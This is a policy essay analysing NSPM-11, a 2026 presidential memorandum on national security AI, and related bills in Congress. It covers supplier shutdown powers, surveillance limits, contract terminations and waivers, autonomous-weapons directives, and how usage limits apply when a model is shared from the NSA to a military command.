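President Trump signed NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, while the courts were still reviewing the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. The policy applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence community and any other agency that uses national security systems. It addresses both senses of "looser" by restricting how much control a supplier may keep over a frontier model and what an agency may do with it.

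Trump's memorandum sets general principles and leaves agency heads to apply them. It does not contain the phrase "any lawful use" or settle the argument over that clause. Hegseth had made the clause his department's policy five months earlier, and in May officials had described an NSA contract that did not include it.

### The policy it replaced

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. A framework issued with NSM-25 listed uses of AI that no national security agency could permit, such as tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. It also required extra checks on uses it classed as high-impact. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework.

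Two former officials assess the change in separate essays in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change, because both memoranda make people in the chain of command answerable for how the government uses AI. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, notes that under Biden a civilian standards body tested frontier models voluntarily submitted to it, whereas Trump told the national security agencies to do the testing themselves. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Trump's memorandum as a shift from caution to speed.

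Horowitz is right about accountability, but the loss of the framework matters more for limits on use. The framework barred every national security user from particular uses of AI, while NSPM-11 rules out censorship, ideological bias and surveillance that is already unlawful or unauthorized.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* blames NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single vendors. The second charge is hard to sustain because the Pentagon's classified systems still depended on Claude alone more than a year into Trump's term.

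### Who can switch a model off

Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company "possesses the capability" to disable a system US personnel depend on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. This wording confuses a supplier's right to switch off a model with its ability to do so. A contract can remove the right, but the ability depends on where the model runs.

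The sentence also leaves unclear whether government approval permits only modifications or also shutdowns. The fact sheet applies "prior approval" to all of these actions, which is the more practical reading because someone has to be able to stop a model that malfunctions while running on a supplier's computers.

On either reading, section 2(c) conflicts most with the supplier limits that work best. A cloud filter that stops forbidden requests would prevent many breaches, but it is also a capability to prevent use. A promise attached to a copy that the NSA runs itself easily complies, because the supplier can't enforce it while the model is running.

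OpenAI's "full discretion" over its filters in the Pentagon contract therefore looks vulnerable. The Pentagon could argue that it gave its approval by signing in February, but it is less clear whether that approval covers every later change to the filters.

### Which surveillance the memorandum forbids

Section 2(d) bars national security agencies from developing or using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The criticism is fair in the hardest case, where an office buys records on several million Americans and has a model profile each of them. If the office's lawyers find this lawful and its director approves it, Section 2(d) does not bar it.

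The word "unauthorized" extends section 2(d)'s ban to searches that are legal but break an agency's own rules. If the NSA copied the exclusion of Americans' data into its internal procedures, an analyst who ignored it would violate presidential policy as well as a contract.

The ban is also wider than some summaries suggest. Its text isn't limited to surveillance of Americans, so it also covers surveillance of a foreigner that breaks the rules on foreign intelligence. The fact sheet describes the ban as covering unlawful surveillance "against the American people", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes it as protecting US citizens. Elsewhere in the same section of the memorandum, Trump does refer to laws that safeguard the privacy of "American citizens", which leaves out the permanent residents whom surveillance law treats as US persons. That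 is probably loose drafting, since the memorandum can't repeal a statute.

### When an agency has to drop a supplier

Section 3(b) is the part of the policy that could most easily lead to different results at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It requires officials to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to section 2, even when the company is only a subcontractor. They can do so "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract, or "for convenience", which requires no breach.

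The Secretary of Defense makes this decision for the Pentagon's systems, the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies' systems, and the heads of other agencies for their own national security systems. Each may also set up a process for waivers of up to a year. Permitted reasons include operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence. An agency head who grants a waiver must personally report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress, and it doesn't prohibit renewals.

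If a supplier repeatedly refuses in its contracts to allow surveillance of Americans, the Secretary could call this a pattern of conduct contrary to section 2 and end the company's Pentagon contracts. The Director of National Intelligence could find that the same refusals are not contrary to section 2, in which case the CIA would keep the model without needing a waiver. The Director could also agree with the Secretary about the pattern but grant the CIA a one-year waiver because no other model does the job. Any of these decisions would comply with the memorandum.

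It is less clear who has authority over the NSA's systems. Section 3(b) takes its division of responsibility from a 2014 information security law, which gives the Secretary authority over sensitive systems that the Pentagon runs and the Director authority over those that an intelligence agency runs. The NSA's systems seem to fit both descriptions. The memorandum has no rule for what happens if the Secretary orders termination and the Director grants a waiver, so the dispute would probably go to the White House, as the one over Mythos did.

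A waiver under section 3(b) would not by itself lift the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic, because the designation rests on a statute and the memorandum does not change the Secretary's statutory powers. The memorandum also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, but a company that lost its contracts for criticizing the government could still make the constitutional argument that Anthropic won before Judge Lin.

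The rule's reach depends largely on what counts as a contrary pattern. Section 2 forbids suppliers to keep the means of blocking or altering a system, but it doesn't forbid limits on use. The introduction to Nguyen's and Horowitz's essays nonetheless describes the rule as aimed at companies that "repeatedly limit government use of their technology". That may well be what the White House had in mind, and Horowitz calls the dispute with Anthropic the "obvious subtext". In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could draft those requirements differently.

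### Whether the Americans'-data exclusion fits

On a plain reading, a promise not to run a model on Americans' data is compatible with section 2(c), because it gives the supplier no means of stopping the model. The promise also shares the aim of section 2(d). In May, the month before NSPM-11 was signed, officials said the White House wanted to use the NSA's contract as a template.

Opponents of the exclusion have a stronger argument under section 2(a), which directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make frontier models broadly available. If the NSA has to filter Americans' messages out of every batch of intercepts before a model can process them, an official could call that a barrier. Whether it is unnecessary depends on how much the official values the protection, and the memorandum includes no test for deciding.

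The remedy for a breach could cause more trouble than the exclusion. If Anthropic could end the licence after a violation and demand that the NSA delete its copy, it would arguably have the power to prevent use, even without technical access. A supplier could avoid this problem by accepting a weaker remedy, such as a report on what went wrong or the right to withhold the next version of the model. The agency would then keep the tool it depends on but still face consequences for a violation.

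### The documents due in September and October

Trump left much of the detail to later documents. Four of them matter here.

| Document | Due | Who writes it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Secretary of Defense | The 2023 version; no revision seems to have been published by early December |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | 3 September | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | The memorandum doesn't require publication |
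| Classified annex | 3 September | Not named | Nothing, because it is classified |
| Standard testing methods | 3 October | Secretary of Defense, through the NSA's director, and Director of National Intelligence | White House officials review the methods before any publication |

Officials could have met the last three deadlines without anyone outside the government knowing. The lack of a public text is stronger evidence that the revision of directive 3000.09 is unfinished, because the Department of Defense announced the 2023 update and presented it as a sign of transparency. But Hegseth's department may be less inclined to publicize a revision, and may have finished one and kept it internal.

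OpenAI's contractual limit on autonomous weapons depends partly on this directive, the department's main policy on such weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012. It contains no specific testing rules for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive applies to the NSA, which is part of the department, but not to the CIA. Its 2023 version exempts cyber capabilities, so most of what the NSA reportedly does with Mythos falls outside it.

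How much intelligence work the directive covers depends on what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted that, a model that proposes targets from intercepted calls might need a weapons review even if it never controlled a missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. CSIS has identified a gap, because a commander with only minutes to check a target depends heavily on the software that proposed it. But a definition that wide could also cover ordinary intelligence analysis, so a revised directive would have to specify how direct the link to a strike must be.

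Testing methods may be the easiest part to share, because the NSA and the Army can disagree about whether to allow a use and still want to know how often a model invents a fact or misidentifies a vehicle. Common tests would at least keep buyers from repeating the same work, though a model accurate enough to sort emails may be too unreliable to choose targets.

### What Congress is considering

The bills that authorize intelligence and defense spending for fiscal 2027 would add some common rules. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has eleven sections on AI. The committee approved the bill 14 to 3 on 20 May, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich said they voted against it because the majority had prevented debate on certain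 classified activities that they found troubling. They did not say whether those activities involve AI.

None of the eleven sections requires or forbids an "any lawful use" clause, and none restricts the use of models on Americans' data. Most would make the agencies examine and report what they do:

- **Targeting.** The Director of National Intelligence would have 60 days to review the policies on AI in intelligence that informs lethal strikes, and 90 days to review the actual workflows. A report to the intelligence committees would list the tools, their level of autonomy and whether a person must check their output.
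- **New uses.** Every 180 days, the committees would get a classified report on novel uses that agencies are considering for the coming year. These include uses that contravene a restriction in an agency's own inventory of its AI uses.
- **AI agents.** No outside department could feed intelligence agencies' information to an AI agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions itself, until the Director had reviewed the controls on access. The review could take up to a year.
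- **Labels.** Agencies would have to mark intelligence useful for lethal targeting to show which AI system they used and for what task.
- **Banned models.** Agencies could not use a model found to have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of adults without consent, unless they added safeguards or the supplier fixed the fault.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote the provisions on targeting, new uses and labels. His office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* describes the labels as visible to all users, "including military personnel". The bill's requirement is somewhat narrower. The label has to stay visible to anyone who handles the data on an intelligence community system, whatever organisation they work for. It doesn't clearly have to stay on the product if an officer copies it to a military command's own network, where the officers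 planning a strike may be working.

The House Intelligence Committee approved its version in July. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, the bill would establish in law a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and increase funding for access to frontier models. The government has had such an officer before, but in July it was unclear whether anyone was doing the job. A vacancy would also affect the Senate's bill, which assigns the same officer to review how agencies test AI.

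Congress often passes the intelligence bill as part of the annual defense bill, and it may do so again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December, includes an intelligence authorization act as one of its nine divisions. The defense bill's military research provisions include a pilot programme on automated tools to secure the data in AI systems and requirements for the autonomy of unmanned surface vessels. Neither addresses what a supplier may forbid.

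The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on the same day, based on the version it approved in June and the one the House passed in July. But Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that each chamber had released its own version, so the bill was not yet law and could still change. Negotiators can still remove committees' provisions at this stage. For example, Zengerle's *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (2026) reports that they removed measures to increase intelligence sharing with Israel, a subject the Senate's intelligence bill had also covered. The Senate committee's AI provisions are therefore best treated as proposals until Congress passes a final text.

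### One rule, many rules, or a minimum

Nguyen asks whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress "gets to draw that line" between acceptable and unacceptable uses. A related question is whether there should be one line for every national security user or several.

One argument for uniform limits is that agencies share people, data and software. If the NSA may not use a model to profile Americans but a military office may, the government can move the work to that office. One set of rules would remove that temptation, make training easier and spare small contractors from building a separate version of a product for each customer. Trump sought some uniformity when he asked for a policy on national security systems that stays close to the rules for civilian agencies. Under section 2(b), agencies are also to share AI technologies across missions where possible.

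Choosing a single rule is difficult. Allowing everyone "any lawful use" would remove the NSA's exclusion, even though the agency was reportedly willing to accept that exclusion. Strictly excluding Americans' data would be unworkable for offices such as military hospitals, so a uniform rule would have to restrict a use instead, such as surveillance of Americans. But Hegseth has already rejected roughly that limit.

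Limits fitted to each mission avoid that choice. It makes sense to require more human checking in targeting, where a false lead can kill someone, than in a search for software flaws, where it wastes an analyst's time. An agency's lawyers also know its work better than a committee writing rules for every agency. Most current arrangements came from this approach, including OpenAI's decision to leave NSA use to a separate agreement.

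The weakness of fitting limits to each agency is that missions overlap. The NSA supports combat operations, and the combatant commands have large intelligence staffs. When two offices do the same work under different terms, what the model may do depends on the office rather than the work. Congress also has a harder time tracking these limits because they are spread across many contracts, some of them classified.

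Congress could combine parts of both approaches by setting a minimum and allowing stricter terms. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into law, including its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. That would make the policy harder for a later president to reverse. But a law against unlawful surveillance adds little if it doesn't define what is unlawful. To affect the office with the purchased records, the law would need a specific rule, such as requiring a court order before anyone assembles a profile of an American from bought data.

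A minimum set by law would clearly fall within the existing overseers' job, unlike a promise to a supplier. The Secretary of Defense also couldn't waive that minimum unless Congress let him.

Limits that Congress sets as a minimum could come to be treated as a maximum. A government lawyer could argue that Congress had considered AI surveillance and forbidden only certain kinds, so a supplier that wants stricter limits is second-guessing elected lawmakers. Congress could address this by stating in the statute that agencies may accept stricter terms and may not terminate under section 3(b) because a supplier requests them.

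Congress is also slow, and rules that named particular techniques would soon be out of date. A modest alternative is for Congress to require notice of exceptions, as in its *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which leaves the weapons directive to the Pentagon but makes the department report waivers. The same approach would work for waivers under section 3(b). Horowitz raises a more basic worry, that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules Congress sets. None of the three approaches solves that, though a public statute at least gives courts and voters a definite standard to hold officials to.

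### A model that moves from the NSA to a military command

Section 4(f) of NSPM-11 is a practical test of these arguments. In it, Trump told the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" by 3 October. The exchanges are to work across separately secured networks, for tasks that several agencies share.

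Suppose the NSA licenses a model under a contract that excludes surveillance of Americans and has no "any lawful use" clause. Its engineers adapt the model to find mentions of arms shipments in intercepted messages, and the agency places the adapted version in the exchange. A combatant command downloads it. The command wants to use it to sort foreign intercepts that the NSA has passed on, and then to search purchased phone records, many of them Americans'. Finally, it wants the model to suggest targets for an air strike. (If the model were Anthropic's, the Pentagon's designation would stop the command before any of this began, unless it had its own exception.)

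The command must follow the law and the department's own policies whatever the contract says, but these may not be the same rules that bound the NSA. The copied model retains its trained refusals and any changes the NSA made to them, so a version trained to help with hacking will also help the command with hacking. The copy does not include the filters on the supplier's servers.

A licence normally lets a customer pass on only what the supplier agreed to, so the NSA may need the supplier's permission to share the model at all. If the contract allows sharing within the government, it may or may not require the recipient to accept the NSA's limits. If the command has its own contract with the same supplier that permits "any lawful use", it could claim that those terms apply to every copy it holds.

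The table assumes that Congress sets the minimum described above, which requires a court order to profile an American using purchased data.

| Task at the command | "Any lawful use" for everyone | No surveillance of Americans for everyone | Terms fitted to each office | Minimum set by Congress, with the NSA's stricter terms carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort foreign intercepts | Allowed if lawful | Allowed | Depends on the command's terms | Allowed |
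| Profile Americans from purchased records | Allowed if lawyers approve | Barred | Depends on the command's terms | Barred by the NSA's terms; without them, needs a court order |
| Suggest strike targets | Allowed if law and policy permit | Allowed if law and policy permit | Depends on the command's terms | Allowed unless the NSA's licence forbids it |

A uniform rule is the clearest option, and under either version the command knows its limits before it downloads anything. But under "any lawful use", the NSA's willingness to accept stricter limits than the law requires has no effect. The exchange would in effect remove a limit from a model only because the model had moved.

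Limits written separately for each office work worst in this case. If the limits apply to the NSA, they end when the file leaves its network, and the NSA could ask the command to run a search that the NSA's own contract forbids. If they apply to the mission, the command has to decide whether choosing targets from intercepted calls is intelligence or combat. Reasonable officers could disagree, and those who want the search will prefer the answer that permits it.

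A minimum with stricter terms carried over seems the best of these options, as long as there is a clear default for sharing models. The simplest default would be that a shared model keeps the limits of its original licence unless the supplier agrees to change them. The Senate's provisions on AI agents could be adapted to administer this. They would have the Director consider requiring anyone who connects an agent to intelligence data to document the agent's access and purpose and give notice of changes. The same documents could list a model's permitted uses. The drawback is that some commands would avoid models that come with limits, so the NSA would share less of what it builds.

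Even this default would not cover the model's answers. The NSA could run the intercepts through the model itself and send the command a list of probable arms dealers, and a limit on who may use the model would not stop the command from using the list. The Senate's labels would help if they stayed with the list on the command's own network, because an officer who knows that a model produced the list, and which one, can ask for a second check before anyone acts on it.
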